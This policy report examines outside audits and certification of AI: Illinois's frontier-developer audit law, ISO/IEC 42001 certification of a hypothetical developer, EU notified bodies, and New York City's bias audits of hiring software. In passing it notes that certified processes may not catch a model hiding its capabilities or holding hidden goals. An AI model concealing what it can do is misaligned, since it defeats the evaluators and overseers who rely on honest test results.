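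California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are very similar to Illinois's law in scope and substance, according to DLA Piper (2026), but neither requires an audit. Both require large developers to publish a framework, comply with it and report serious incidents. If a company in those states quietly stopped following its framework, officials would probably find out only from a whistleblower, an incident or their own investigation. New York's legislature passed an audit requirement in the original RAISE Act, but it was dropped during months of negotiation heavily influenced by the industry, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights.

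If a future federal audit law had requirements at least substantially equivalent to Illinois's, the state agency could designate it, and a developer could then comply with the federal law instead of the Illinois one.

### The two bills that AVERI endorsed

AVERI had endorsed two earlier Illinois bills that shared a title and an audit section. Sen. Mary Edly-Allen, who later sponsored SB 315, filed SB 3261 on 3 February 2026 (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3261*, 2026). Rep. Daniel Didech introduced HB 4705 (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*).

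The bills would have put into law several ideas from AVERI's January paper. An auditor with access to non-public records would have checked whether the company had kept its own promises. The auditor would also have listed any promise too unclear to check, judged whether the company's redactions were reasonable, and looked for misleading statements. Each audit would have needed an expert in corporate compliance and an expert in AI model safety. The attorney general could have read the full report on request.

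Neither bill became law. HB 4705 was still in committee in June, according to PolicyRisk's *Artificial Intelligence Safety*. In May, Edly-Allen had amended SB 315, a dormant bill from January 2025, to regulate frontier AI. The House passed it 16 days after the first amendment. Much of the act resembles a third Edly-Allen bill, SB 3312 (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, 2026). That bill's synopsis covers frameworks and incident reports but doesn't mention audits. The final act seems to combine SB 3312's approach with the audit requirement from the two bills that AVERI endorsed.

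The act left out some provisions of the bills AVERI endorsed. It does not explicitly require the auditor to list unclear promises, so the auditor could say nothing about Tarn's "may consult". It also does not give the attorney general a right to the full report on request. But it gives the public more access than the endorsed bills, which did not require companies to publish the audit report at all. The act also added the rules on financial interests and payment.

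The largest loss is a standard for the quality of a company's plan. The endorsed bills required a plan good enough to "prevent unreasonable catastrophic risk" if the company carried it out, and they barred the company from deploying a model that posed such a risk. Tarn would probably have broken both rules. However, the bills did not ask the auditor to judge whether the plan was adequate, so the attorney general and the courts would have had to decide.

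NetChoice objected to the phrase "unreasonable catastrophic risk" in its testimony of 26 May. The phrase does not appear in the act, and LegiScan's history shows no amendment after the Senate vote on 21 May. The objection therefore applied to the bills AVERI had endorsed, but not to the one the House was considering.

### Standards and auditors by 2028

NetChoice's complaint about "generally accepted auditing standards" does apply to the act. In American accounting, the phrase normally refers to the rules for auditing financial statements. No equivalent exists for auditing the safety of frontier models, and the act does not name a body to write one.

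Auditors could follow the assurance standard ISAE 3000 and check a company against the requirements in the act and the company's own framework. But they have no agreed way to apply the standard to those requirements, including how many test records to sample, what makes a test of dangerous abilities adequate, and how large a departure from a framework counts as "material". The act also leaves open whether the auditor should give reasonable or limited assurance, so two companies could publish equally favourable reports that rest on very different amounts of work.

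NetChoice suggested that Illinois first study whether qualified auditors and standards could exist, and only then require audits. The NYU centre replied that the delay until 2028 gives people time to prepare, and that the law will encourage them to develop methods. It suggested that the state agency issue non-binding guidance on what an adequate audit involves. Such guidance would help with the missing details, but a company could ignore it.

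The supply of auditors is a separate problem. In *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers*, Malackowski and Malackowski (2026) argue that the act describes a profession that does not exist, because there is no licence, register or disciplinary board for it. They run an AI assurance company, so they would benefit if such a profession were created. Like Brown, they think accounting firms and specialist evaluators each lack what the other has. They add that many evaluators have research relationships with the developers.

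The act forbids financial interests, which is narrower than the ban on such relationships that the Malackowskis describe. A court might have to decide, for example, whether METR's free use of developers' models counts as a financial interest. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, a nonprofit that supported the bill, expects the four largest accounting firms to do the audits, possibly along with members of the AI Evaluator Forum such as METR and Transluce, according to WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America’s Strongest AI Safety Bill*.

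The audits would not need many people. If each of the ten framework topics took as much work as METR's November assessment of Anthropic (about 27 person-weeks), one audit would occupy about six people for a year, and auditing ten developers would take about 60. The real number is probably lower, because checking that a company ran a test is usually easier than measuring how fast its research is going. Large accounting firms could supply that many staff. Only some of them would need to understand frontier models, but AI developers also want to hire people with that knowledge.

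By 2028 a developer should be able to find a firm willing to sign an audit report. Outsiders are less likely to be able to tell which firms are qualified, because Illinois has no body to inspect auditors' work. Auditors may have some experience by then if the six companies that promised the White House they would hire auditors by the end of December 2026 do so.

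## Accredited certifiers: ISO/IEC 42001 and the EU's notified bodies

Illinois will let a developer hire an auditor whom nobody has approved or inspected. Older industries avoid this through accreditation, formal recognition that a certifier is competent and impartial. A standards body such as ISO writes the requirements. A certifier, usually a private company, checks whether a client meets them and, if so, issues a certificate. An accreditation body checks the certifier by reading its procedures and watching its auditors at work.

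UKAS is Britain's accreditation body, and the ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB) is a leading one in the United States. When the accounting firm Sensiba applied to certify AI companies, ANAB examined its policies, its audit process and how well it carried them out. Accreditation bodies also evaluate one another so that a certificate from one country counts in others, an aim UKAS sums up as "accredited once, accepted everywhere". Since January 2026 a single organisation has coordinated this system worldwide, according to BIPM's *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated*. Some certifiers still obtain accreditation from several bodies. BSI (2026) announced in March that American, British and Dutch bodies had accredited it for AI work.

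### The rules a certifier works under

India's accreditation body, NABCB, publishes a checklist for certifiers that want to work on AI. The checklist, *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), reproduces clauses from ISO/IEC 17021-1, which covers certifiers of management systems in any field, and ISO/IEC 42006, which adds requirements for AI.

ISO/IEC 17021-1 bars a certifier from offering any consultancy on management systems. If the certifier has carried out a client's internal audits, or a related company has advised the client, it should normally wait two years before certifying that client. Its auditors may describe a fault but may not suggest the cause or the solution. The people who did the audit may not decide whether to grant the certificate.

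A client that disagrees with a decision can appeal, and an outsider can complain about a certified company. In both cases, people with no earlier involvement must make or approve the decision. When handling a complaint, the certifier must consider whether the client's management system is working, and it may visit at short notice or unannounced. The certifier, the client and the complainant decide together whether to make the outcome public.

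The certifier must also return at least once a calendar year for a surveillance audit, which covers less than the original one. It must suspend a certificate if the client seriously or persistently fails to meet the requirements, or refuses these visits. A suspension usually lasts no more than six months. If the client doesn't fix the problem by the certifier's deadline, the certifier withdraws the certificate or narrows what it covers. A client that loses its certificate must stop advertising it, but can keep selling its products unless a law or contract requires certification.

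### Tarn applies for a certificate

The main standard for certifying AI companies is ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023. It covers an AI management system, meaning the policies, objectives and processes by which an organisation develops, provides or uses AI. Suppose Tarn, the hypothetical developer whose weak safety framework would pass an Illinois audit, wants a certificate to show business customers.

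Tarn first proposes a scope, which might include the service that businesses pay for and leave out an experimental model that only Tarn's researchers use. The certifier must check that the scope includes all the significant processes and risks relevant to the AI system, but a certificate does not have to cover the whole company. For example, the certificate that AWS, Amazon's cloud business, announced in November 2024 covered four named services. Tarn also writes a statement of applicability, which lists the controls it chose from the standard and explains any it left out.

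The audit has two stages. In stage 1, the certifier reads Tarn's policies, risk assessment and other documents to learn how the system is supposed to work and whether Tarn is ready for a full audit. If it found that Tarn had not finished assessing how a new model could affect the public, it would warn Tarn that this could count as a nonconformity (a failure to meet a specific requirement) and might postpone stage 2.

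In stage 2, auditors visit Tarn to check whether it does what its documents describe. They can do part of this work remotely if the certifier has analysed the risks. They interview staff, watch processes and sample records. Suppose Tarn's rules require a safety manager to approve every model update, and Tarn made 40 updates last year. The auditors pick 10 at random and find one that nobody approved. They record a nonconformity and the evidence for it.

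They may have been lucky to find it. If two of the 40 updates lacked approval, the chance that a sample of 10 would miss both is:

(30/40) × (29/39) ≈ 0.56.

The auditors would therefore have found nothing wrong more than half the time. ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires the audit report to state that the auditors worked from a sample, but the report goes to Tarn, and the public normally sees only the certificate.

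Tarn has to work out why the approval was missing and correct the problem. If the nonconformity is major, meaning that it casts doubt on whether the management system can achieve its purpose, the certifier must verify the correction before granting a certificate. If the certifier can't do so within six months of the end of stage 2, it has to repeat that stage. For a minor nonconformity, the certifier only has to accept Tarn's plan for correcting it. Someone outside the audit team then reviews the file and decides whether to grant the certificate.

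The certificate normally lasts three years. Auditors return in the first and second years to check earlier faults, complaints and changes to the management system, and do a fuller audit in the third year before renewing the certificate. Tarn must also tell the certifier promptly about major changes to its management system. Releasing a much more capable model would not necessarily count as such a change, although under AVERI's proposal a material change to a model would be a reason to suspend an audit's conclusions.

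Certification might put some pressure on Tarn to tighten its lax threshold for treating a model as dangerous. The certifier has to confirm that Tarn has identified the controls its own risk assessment calls for, so it could object if Tarn had rated biological misuse as a severe risk and done almost nothing about it. But ISO/IEC 42001 does not set a score that a model must achieve, so Tarn could still get its certificate with the lax threshold if its managers had considered the threshold, recorded their reasons and followed it.

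### What ISO/IEC 42006 adds

An auditor who can inspect a factory's quality system may not know what to ask an AI developer. In July 2025, ISO published ISO/IEC 42006, which sets extra requirements for certifiers that work with ISO/IEC 42001 (ISO, 2025). The new standard supplements ISO/IEC 17021-1.

According to NABCB, each auditor needs at least four years of full-time work in information technology or data protection and at least one year related to AI systems. Auditors also need 24 hours of relevant training and recent experience of auditing management systems. The team as a whole must understand machine learning, AI law, risk assessment, bias and the client's industry. It must also be able to trace signs of an incident that seriously harmed people back to the part of the management system that failed.

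These requirements are reasonable for judging whether a company has a sound process but low for judging a frontier developer's technical evidence, since someone with one year of AI experience would struggle to tell whether a test for hidden goals was any good. The standard allows outside technical experts to advise the audit team but not to act as auditors. For up to two years after the year of publication, people who lead audits can substitute three audits of information security systems for three of AI management systems.

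ISO/IEC 42006 is stricter about conflicts of interest. A certifier cannot advise its AI clients on information security, data protection or risk management, or do their internal audits under another name. It cannot outsource the certification work. It also needs insurance or equivalent cover for losses its errors might cause, in proportion to its clients' revenue. This could be expensive for a certifier with a client as large as Google or Anthropic. ISO's (2025) final draft also includes an annex on how long an audit should take, taking into account the number of people involved in the life cycle of the client's AI systems.

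Before the audit, the client must declare any relevant material it will not show, such as source code or raw data. The certifier then decides whether it can do an adequate audit without that material. If it can't, it must tell the client that the audit cannot go ahead until they agree on access. OpenAI's assessors can ask for more access and report a refusal, but they carry on with what they have. A certifier has a stronger position because it can withhold the certificate the client wants, although the client could still look for a less demanding certifier.

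Accreditation bodies have begun applying the new standard. ANAB's *ISO/IEC 42001 Artificial Intelligence Management Systems* lists it among the requirements for certifiers. IAF (2025) reported that Canada's accreditation body used a draft of the standard to accredit its first certifier for AI management systems, then began moving that certifier to the final text.

### Anthropic's certificate

Anthropic is one of the frontier developers that hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. It announced in January 2025 that Schellman, a certifier accredited by ANAB, had issued the certificate (Anthropic, 2025). ISO/IEC 42006 came out six months later, so Schellman's original audit could not have followed the final version of its requirements. On the normal three-year cycle, the certificate would be due for renewal around January 2028.

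Anthropic described the certificate as independent validation that it had a comprehensive framework for identifying, assessing and reducing risks. The framework includes policies for responsible development, testing and monitoring, information for users, and clear responsibilities for staff. A company choosing a supplier can reasonably infer that an outside auditor found these processes in place within the certificate's scope, and that Anthropic corrected any major faults the auditor found.

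Public listings are less clear about how much of Anthropic the certificate covers. The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) gives neither a scope nor an expiry date for it. Anthropic lists the standard among the credentials for its commercial products, such as Claude for Work, and offers its compliance documents through an online portal. According to Schellman's *ISO Business Policy*, anyone can use the certifier's directory to check whether a client's certificate is still valid.

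The certificate does not show that any Claude model is safe. A certificate for a management system must state that it does not authorise the holder to label products, and the holder may not imply that the certifier has approved a product. An auditor might confirm that Anthropic tests its models for dangerous abilities, records the results and has a senior person review them. But meeting the standard does not establish whether those tests would catch a model that was hiding what it could do.

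Anthropic had held its certificate for more than a year when it published the argument about automated research that METR found inadequate. The certifier and METR can both be right, because a company can have a documented process for assessing risk, follow it, and still produce a weak assessment. METR found the weakness because it examined the argument itself.

### Which systems need outside assessment in Europe

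ISO/IEC 42001 certification is voluntary, but under the European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, "high-risk" AI systems must pass a conformity assessment before companies can sell them. The assessment checks whether a system meets the legal requirements. In some cases the assessor must be a notified body, an outside organisation that a member state has designated for the purpose.

Most kinds of high-risk systems do not need outside assessment, although press accounts often say that all of them do. One group of high-risk systems covers uses in eight sensitive areas listed in Annex III of the act. In seven of them, including hiring, education and credit scoring, the provider (the act's term for the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name) checks its own system. ISO calls this a first-party activity, and no verification body is involved.

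The eighth area is biometrics, which includes recognising people at a distance, categorising them by their physical features, and inferring their emotions. A biometrics provider can check its own system only if it has fully applied either harmonised standards, which are European standards that give a legal presumption of compliance, or substitute specifications from the European Commission. Otherwise it needs a notified body.

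The other group is AI systems that perform a safety function in a regulated product or are themselves such a product. Their providers follow the procedure in the law for that product. Many medical devices already need a notified body, which would now check the AI requirements too. Toy makers can check their own products if they have followed harmonised standards that cover all the safety requirements. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the AI Act in July 2026, confirms that adding AI to a product does not by itself remove this option. To use it for a product with high-risk AI, the maker must also have applied standards or specifications that cover all the requirements for such AI.

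| Type of AI | Who assesses it before sale |
|---|---|
| Hiring, education, credit scoring, migration and other Annex III uses outside biometrics | The provider |
| Biometric identification, biometric categorisation and emotion recognition | The provider, if it has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications; otherwise a notified body |
| Safety functions in medical devices, toys, lifts and similar products | A notified body or the manufacturer, depending on the product's own law |
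| Safety functions in machinery | Separate machinery rules, after the 2026 amendments |
| General-purpose models | Nobody under this procedure; providers have other duties |

A system that screens job applicants could affect millions of people without any outside assessment, while one that guesses shoppers' moods might need assessment by a notified body. The rules on which systems need outside assessment are partly based on existing product law, so they are an unreliable guide to how much harm a system could do.

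### What a notified body does

Each member state has a notifying authority that checks whether applicants are competent and independent. If it approves one, it notifies the Commission and the other member states, hence the term "notified", as *Notification* by Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, explains. The Commission and the other member states then have two weeks to object if the applicant is accredited, and two months if it relied on other evidence. Accreditation is therefore a faster route to designation, but the act does not require it.

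A designation covers only certain kinds of work. The 2026 amendments added a list of codes for types of product, biometric system and technology, with separate codes for generative AI, image-processing systems and emerging technologies such as AI agents. A body competent to assess image analysis in a medical scanner is not necessarily authorised to assess an emotion-recognition system.

The act requires a notified body to be independent of the provider, the provider's competitors and anyone else with an economic interest in the system. Neither the body nor its senior managers and assessors may take part in designing, developing, marketing or using high-risk AI systems, except to use assessed systems that they need for their own operations. They also may not do consultancy work that could compromise their judgement. A research group that builds safeguards for one AI company and tests those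 of another would probably have to choose between the two jobs.

For a biometric system, the notified body first examines the provider's quality management system, which covers design, testing, data and what happens after sale. It then examines the biometric system's technical documentation. Unlike an ISO/IEC 42001 certifier, the notified body has to decide whether a specific product meets legal requirements on matters such as accuracy, human oversight and cybersecurity.

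The notified body gets full access to the provider's training and testing data where its task requires it. If the provider's tests are unsatisfactory, the body must run its own. It can also demand access to the trained model and its parameters, but only after other reasonable methods have proved insufficient. The law thus gives notified bodies access comparable to what METR and Apollo had to negotiate.

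If the system passes, the notified body issues a certificate that lasts up to four years for a biometric system and up to five for a product. The body then audits the provider's quality system periodically and has to assess changes that could affect compliance. It can restrict, suspend or withdraw the certificate, and the provider can appeal. A provider can't lawfully put a system on the EU market without a required certificate, so a notified body can block its release there, which neither METR nor an auditor in Illinois can do.

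Providers normally choose and pay their notified body, but the 2026 amendments remove that choice for some large companies. The European AI Office, part of the Commission, now oversees many systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, as well as AI built into very large online platforms. If such a system needs outside assessment, the AI Office is responsible for it and the Commission assigns the work to a notified body. The company still pays the body directly but cannot choose a lenient one. The Commission can withdraw the work immediately if the body does it badly.

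### A postponed start

The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. The amendments postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The European Union said it delayed the rules because standards were late and national authorities and assessment arrangements were not ready.

Late standards can also mean more work for notified bodies. A biometrics provider can't check its own system against harmonised standards that don't exist, so without substitute specifications it must go to a notified body. If the standards are still missing in December 2027, demand for outside assessment will be highest while the assessors are still new.

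It is hard to say how many bodies member states have designated under the AI Act. Article 35, reproduced in DATUREX's *Identification numbers and lists of notified bodies*, requires the Commission to publish the official list and keep it up to date. The July regulation gives no total, but there are signs of slow progress. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* reports that most member states were behind schedule a week before their August 2025 deadline for naming the authorities that would run the system. According to Medtech Insight's *Notified Bodies Warn Of Hurdles In The Way Of Their AI Designations*, existing notified bodies for medical devices have warned that some countries are late in appointing the authorities that would designate them for AI.

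The amendments are meant to prevent a bottleneck. For 18 months from 27 July 2026, a body that already assesses regulated products can also assess the AI in them if its existing designation included checks of its independence and competence. It must apply for a full AI designation by 28 January 2028, six months before the product rules take effect, so the concession will mainly help manufacturers that seek an assessment early. Bodies designated under several product laws will have to apply only once.

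Many systems will not need an assessment even after the rules begin. If a provider has lawfully sold at least one unit of a system before the relevant date, it can keep selling the same type and model without certification, as long as it does not significantly change the design. Systems meant for public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030. The exemption spares companies from recertifying old products but gives them a reason to release new ones just before the deadline. It will matter less for AI systems that companies frequently redesign.

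### External evaluators under the code of practice

No notified body has to approve a general-purpose model such as GPT-6 or Claude before its release in Europe. The AI Act instead requires the developers of the most capable models to test them and to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, such as help with biological weapons or loss of human control. The voluntary *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes how to do this.

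Developers that sign the code's safety and security chapter agree to have independent external evaluators test their models for systemic risks, as well as testing the models themselves. The evaluators need expertise in the risk concerned, technical skill in testing models and adequate information security. Developers must give them enough access, information and time to do the work.

A developer does not need external evaluators if it can show that the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if it has searched early, for example through a public call, and found nobody qualified. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This exception is understandable in a field with few evaluators, but it depends on how hard the developer looks.

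The code's evaluators have much less authority than notified bodies. The developer chooses them, and no public authority designates or accredits them for the task. They measure risks but do not certify that the model meets a legal requirement. The developer sends the AI Office any available evaluator reports along with its own report, in which it must explain its choice of evaluators or why it used none. The developer makes the first decision about whether the risk is acceptable, though the Commission can evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do so.

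Signing the code does not prove compliance either. The European Union states that such codes have "limited legal effect" and give no presumption of conformity, although developers can use a code that the Commission has found adequate to show how they meet their obligations. A certificate from a notified body would give regulators a firmer conclusion, but the body would first need agreed requirements for what makes a frontier model safe enough. The AI Act does list legal requirements for biometric systems, but even for those the detailed standards are late.

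## New York City's bias audits of hiring software

Under the EU's AI Act, a company that sells hiring software will check its own product. New York City's Local Law 144 has required outside audits of such software since July 2023. The city was the first jurisdiction in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms, according to *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024). These audits are far simpler than the ones Illinois will require of frontier developers, but people have had more than three years to see how the law works in practice.

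### Who needs an audit

The city council passed the law in late 2021 and left the details to the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which also enforces it. The department's final rule (2023) explains that employers and employment agencies may not use an "automated employment decision tool" unless someone has audited it for bias within the past year. The duty falls on the employer, although most employers rent the software from a vendor. The city can regulate employers within its borders but has little power over software companies based elsewhere.

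To count as such a tool, software must use machine learning or a similar technique to produce a simple output, such as a score or a ranking. The employer must also use that output in one of three ways:

- relying on it alone
- giving it more weight than any other criterion
- using it to overrule a conclusion based on other factors, including a person's judgement.

Suppose two employers license the same program. One gives the program's score 40% of the weight in its decisions and gives work experience and an interview 30% each, so it needs an audit. The other gives the score 30% and the other two factors 35% each, so it doesn't. Employers decide for themselves whether they need an audit, and a job seeker has no formal way to challenge that decision.

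The auditor must be independent, which *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) describes as having no financial stake in the product's success or the employer's finances. Nobody licenses or accredits auditors. The employer must post a summary of the results conspicuously in the employment section of its website and tell candidates that it uses the tool. Penalties run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

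### The impact ratio

The city prescribes the calculation. For each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two, the auditor works out what share of applicants the software selected, then compares it with the share for the most selected group:

impact ratio = group's selection rate ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

If the software selects 40 of 100 applicants in one group and 24 of 80 in another, the selection rates are 40% and 30%. The second group's impact ratio is 0.30 ÷ 0.40 = 0.75.

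US regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination, a convention known as the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 does not adopt it or set any other pass mark. An employer with a ratio of 0.75 has to publish the figure but can keep using the software. The city's guidance says employers do not have to act on the results, according to National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

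The 0.8 threshold arguably should not be a strict limit. In the example, two more selections from the second group would raise its ratio to 0.81. If the software treated both groups alike, chance would still produce a gap at least as large as the example's original one, in either direction, about one time in six.

When a tool scores applicants instead of selecting them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median for the whole sample. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, object that employers set their own cut-offs, which may be far from the median. If half the men and half the women score above the median, the impact ratio is a perfect 1.0, even if the employer interviews only the top 5% and nearly all of those are men.

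A bias audit is mostly evaluation, because the auditor measures a rate without judging it against a claim or a threshold. The city is responsible for deciding whether an employer has met the law's requirements, which is a verifier's job.

### Eighteen reports from 391 employers

In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers for audit reports, as if looking for a job. Wright and colleagues had drawn the employers at random from a list of 511 that combined companies that had hired Cornell graduates, leading providers of internships, and employers from an earlier pilot search. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer. They did not apply for jobs, so they could not see notices that employers sent only to applicants.

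The researchers found 18 employers with audit reports and 13 with notices to candidates. Only 11 had posted both. The sample included employers found in a pilot search for published audits, which probably made the count higher than it would have been among ordinary employers.

Nobody knows how many of these employers the law covered, so the roughly 95% for which no audit report was found were not necessarily breaking it. The 18 reports would mean 90% compliance if the law covered 20 employers, but 6% if it covered 300. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer has broken the law.

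The researchers list seven possible reasons for a missing report. The employer may not use such a tool, or may have decided that the law doesn't cover how it uses one. It may never have heard of the law, may still be looking for an auditor, or may have an audit and be keeping it private. It may have posted the report where nobody can find it, or sent its notice directly to applicants. Only some of these are violations. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One employer said it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York City, so its missing audit was a sign that the law had changed what it did.

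Groves and colleagues found that software vendors had lobbied for the narrower definitions that give employers this discretion, while civil society groups had warned that employers would use the wording to declare themselves exempt. One advantage of the narrow definition is that it gives employers a reason to rely less on the software. Wright and colleagues would still prefer the law to cover any system that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, regardless of how employers say they use the result. Illinois's law on frontier developers leaves companies less discretion because it defines coverage by computing power and revenue.

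Employers also have a reason to hide a bad result. A published ratio below 0.8 could help someone sue the employer, or prompt an investigation by the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces job discrimination laws. Wright and colleagues calculated that a single violation could cost at most $547,500 a year in city penalties, and a discrimination case could cost much more. In the reports they found, only 9 of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8. Auditors interviewed for the companion study by Groves and colleagues said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below 0.8, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. The published audits may therefore make hiring software look fairer than it is.

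In April 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to give low priority to cases based on a practice's unequal effects. In December 2025 New York State wrote into its human rights law that a practice can be discriminatory because of its effects, even if nobody intended them. State courts had largely accepted this already, according to National Law Review. An employer with a low ratio may now have less to fear from the EEOC, but it still risks a case under state law.

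### Audits with missing people

Gerchick and colleagues spent more than a year collecting every bias audit they could find. By early November 2024 they had 116 audits in 44 reports, posted by 31 organisations. They found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue. They found 2024 successors for just 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, although an employer that has stopped using a tool no longer needs to audit it.

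In this collection, 53% of the audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. That seems to contradict the earlier finding of 9 low ratios in 386, but the first figure counts audits and the second counts individual ratios. The 13 different reports that Wright and colleagues analysed had about 30 ratios each. If each ratio had an independent 2.3% chance of being low, the chance that a report would contain at least one is:

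1 − 0.977³⁰ ≈ 0.50.

Low ratios probably cluster in certain tools, so this is only a rough check, but it shows that the two results can both be right.

A larger problem is that many applicants don't state their race or sex. In 83% of the audits, this information was missing for some of the people the tool had assessed, and in several it was missing for well over half. The auditor must report how many people lack this information but leaves them out of the ratios.

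Suppose that in the earlier example another 20 applicants had not stated their group, and all of them belonged to the second one. If the software had rejected all 20, that group's selection rate would be 24%, and its ratio would fall from 0.75 to 0.60. If it had selected all 20, the rate would be 44%, higher than the first group's. Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the audits that gave enough information, and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They acknowledge that the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the rest, the figure fell to 28%.

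The rules also let auditors leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, because a ratio based on only a few people can be misleading. This is statistically sound, but the groups left out are mostly Native American and Pacific Islander applicants, so the audits provide the least information about them.

Even a complete audit may be based on other employers' hiring. An auditor can pool data from several employers that use the same tool, and readers often cannot tell how much of it came from the employer that posted the report. If there is too little real data, the auditor can use test data. One audit used scores from a random number generator, which could not show anything about how the tool treated real applicants.

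Some auditors go beyond what the law requires and issue a verdict on the tools. One said that tools had "passed" its standards, even in audits that lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants.

### Auditors who couldn't get the data

Groves and colleagues interviewed 17 auditors and other experts between July 2023 and January 2024. Most of the auditors liked the law's aims but did not think it worked well. One was more forgiving, calling the law "the first pancake", meaning a poor first attempt that makes later ones better.

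The auditors' main practical difficulty was getting data. The law binds the employer, but the vendor often holds the records, and the auditor has no legal right to see them. Vendors worried about exposing trade secrets or sensitive information, and nondisclosure agreements between employers and vendors sometimes blocked access. One auditor reported having to be "kind of aggressive" with a vendor to get what the audit required.

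Groves and colleagues suggest that future laws also put audit duties on vendors or hiring platforms, though a city may lack the authority to impose them. Frontier developers build their own models and keep their own test records, so their auditors are less likely to need a third company's cooperation. An auditor checking how a business customer had used the model could still need that customer's cooperation.

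When data on race or sex was missing, some auditors guessed it from applicants' names, although the city's rules forbid this. One client had no data on gender and assumed that half its applicants were women. Auditors also had a lot of freedom to choose which records to use, and one said that an auditor acting in bad faith could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results".

In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) trace such problems to the city's rules, which specify what an audit must report but let the auditor decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. The impact ratio is a very simple measure, but people still disagreed about how to apply it. Gerchick and colleagues found that 54% of audits contained a ratio above 1, which should be impossible if the auditor compares every group with the one selected at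 the highest rate.

The auditors did not agree on what independence meant either. Some employers had another of their own departments do the audit, which they considered independent enough. Some auditors also advised their clients on fixing problems, while others thought giving advice was incompatible with being an auditor. Advice was often more profitable than auditing, which gave auditors another reason to stay on good terms with their paying clients.

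### The state checks the city

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits state and local government, published a review of how the city enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller concluded that enforcement was "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

The city relied mainly on complaints. The Comptroller's staff tested this by calling 311, the city's information line, to report problems with hiring tools, and 75% of the calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt recount in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer accused of the violation. Both work for DCI Consulting, which sells bias audits and produced a fifth of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected.

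Better call handling would help, but complaints are a poor way to enforce this law. Job seekers usually learn from the employer's notice that software has assessed them, so employers that send no notice are the least likely to face complaints. The department received very few complaints and had not looked into why.

The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving audit quality, auditor independence, data and methods, and how companies posted the results. These violations were not confirmed, but a few borderline cases can't explain a gap this large. According to DLA Piper, the department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

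All 32 companies came from lists of employers with published audits, compiled by researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union. The city therefore reviewed only employers that had at least tried to comply, not those that had published nothing.

It is not clear how far the department could have pursued the others. Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gives it no power to investigate proactively or demand documents. Timko and Schmidt report that the Comptroller found the law allows proactive enforcement but the department rarely uses it. Both could be right if the department can look for violations without a complaint but cannot force employers to hand over records.

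The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. People can infer little from a missing audit, so the department was unlikely to see such evidence without looking for it. It agreed to adopt 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route and track complaints properly, train its staff, consult the technology office, check whether employers renew their audits each year, and use interviews and software demonstrations in its investigations.

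The law was still in force in November 2026, when *State And Local Laws Protecting Workers In The Age Of AI* (The Legal 500, 2026) listed the city's rules among current protections for workers. The New York City Council (2026) has ordered a study of how these tools and other algorithms affect employees. The study could provide some of the missing figures on how widely employers use the tools.

However, the department declined to research why complaints were so rare, set up a process for finding violators without a complaint, or fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had found. Its promised improvements will mostly affect employers that have published an audit or drawn a complaint. The city is still unlikely to contact an employer that has wrongly decided the law doesn't cover it and has told its applicants nothing.

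## Who pays the verifier

New York's bias auditors depend for their income on the employers they report on, as do auditors in most other industries. The company being audited chooses the auditor, pays it and decides whether to hire it again. This arrangement, called "auditee pays", can distort findings even when nobody intends to lie.

Suppose an auditor charges a developer $1 million a year and expects to keep the client for ten years. A harsh first report could cost the auditor $9 million in future fees, even if the first year's fee is fixed. California bans pay that depends on an audit's result, but such a ban can't remove the auditor's incentive to seek renewal. If the auditor also sells the client advice, it could lose that income too.

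Honest auditors also differ in how strict they are, so the race to the bottom that worried California's legislators could start without any dishonesty. Involvement with a client may affect an auditor's judgement without the auditor noticing. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites psychological work suggesting that auditors cannot stay impartial once they are deeply involved in their clients' interests. It also cites Strobl and Xia's comparison of two credit rating agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more where the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

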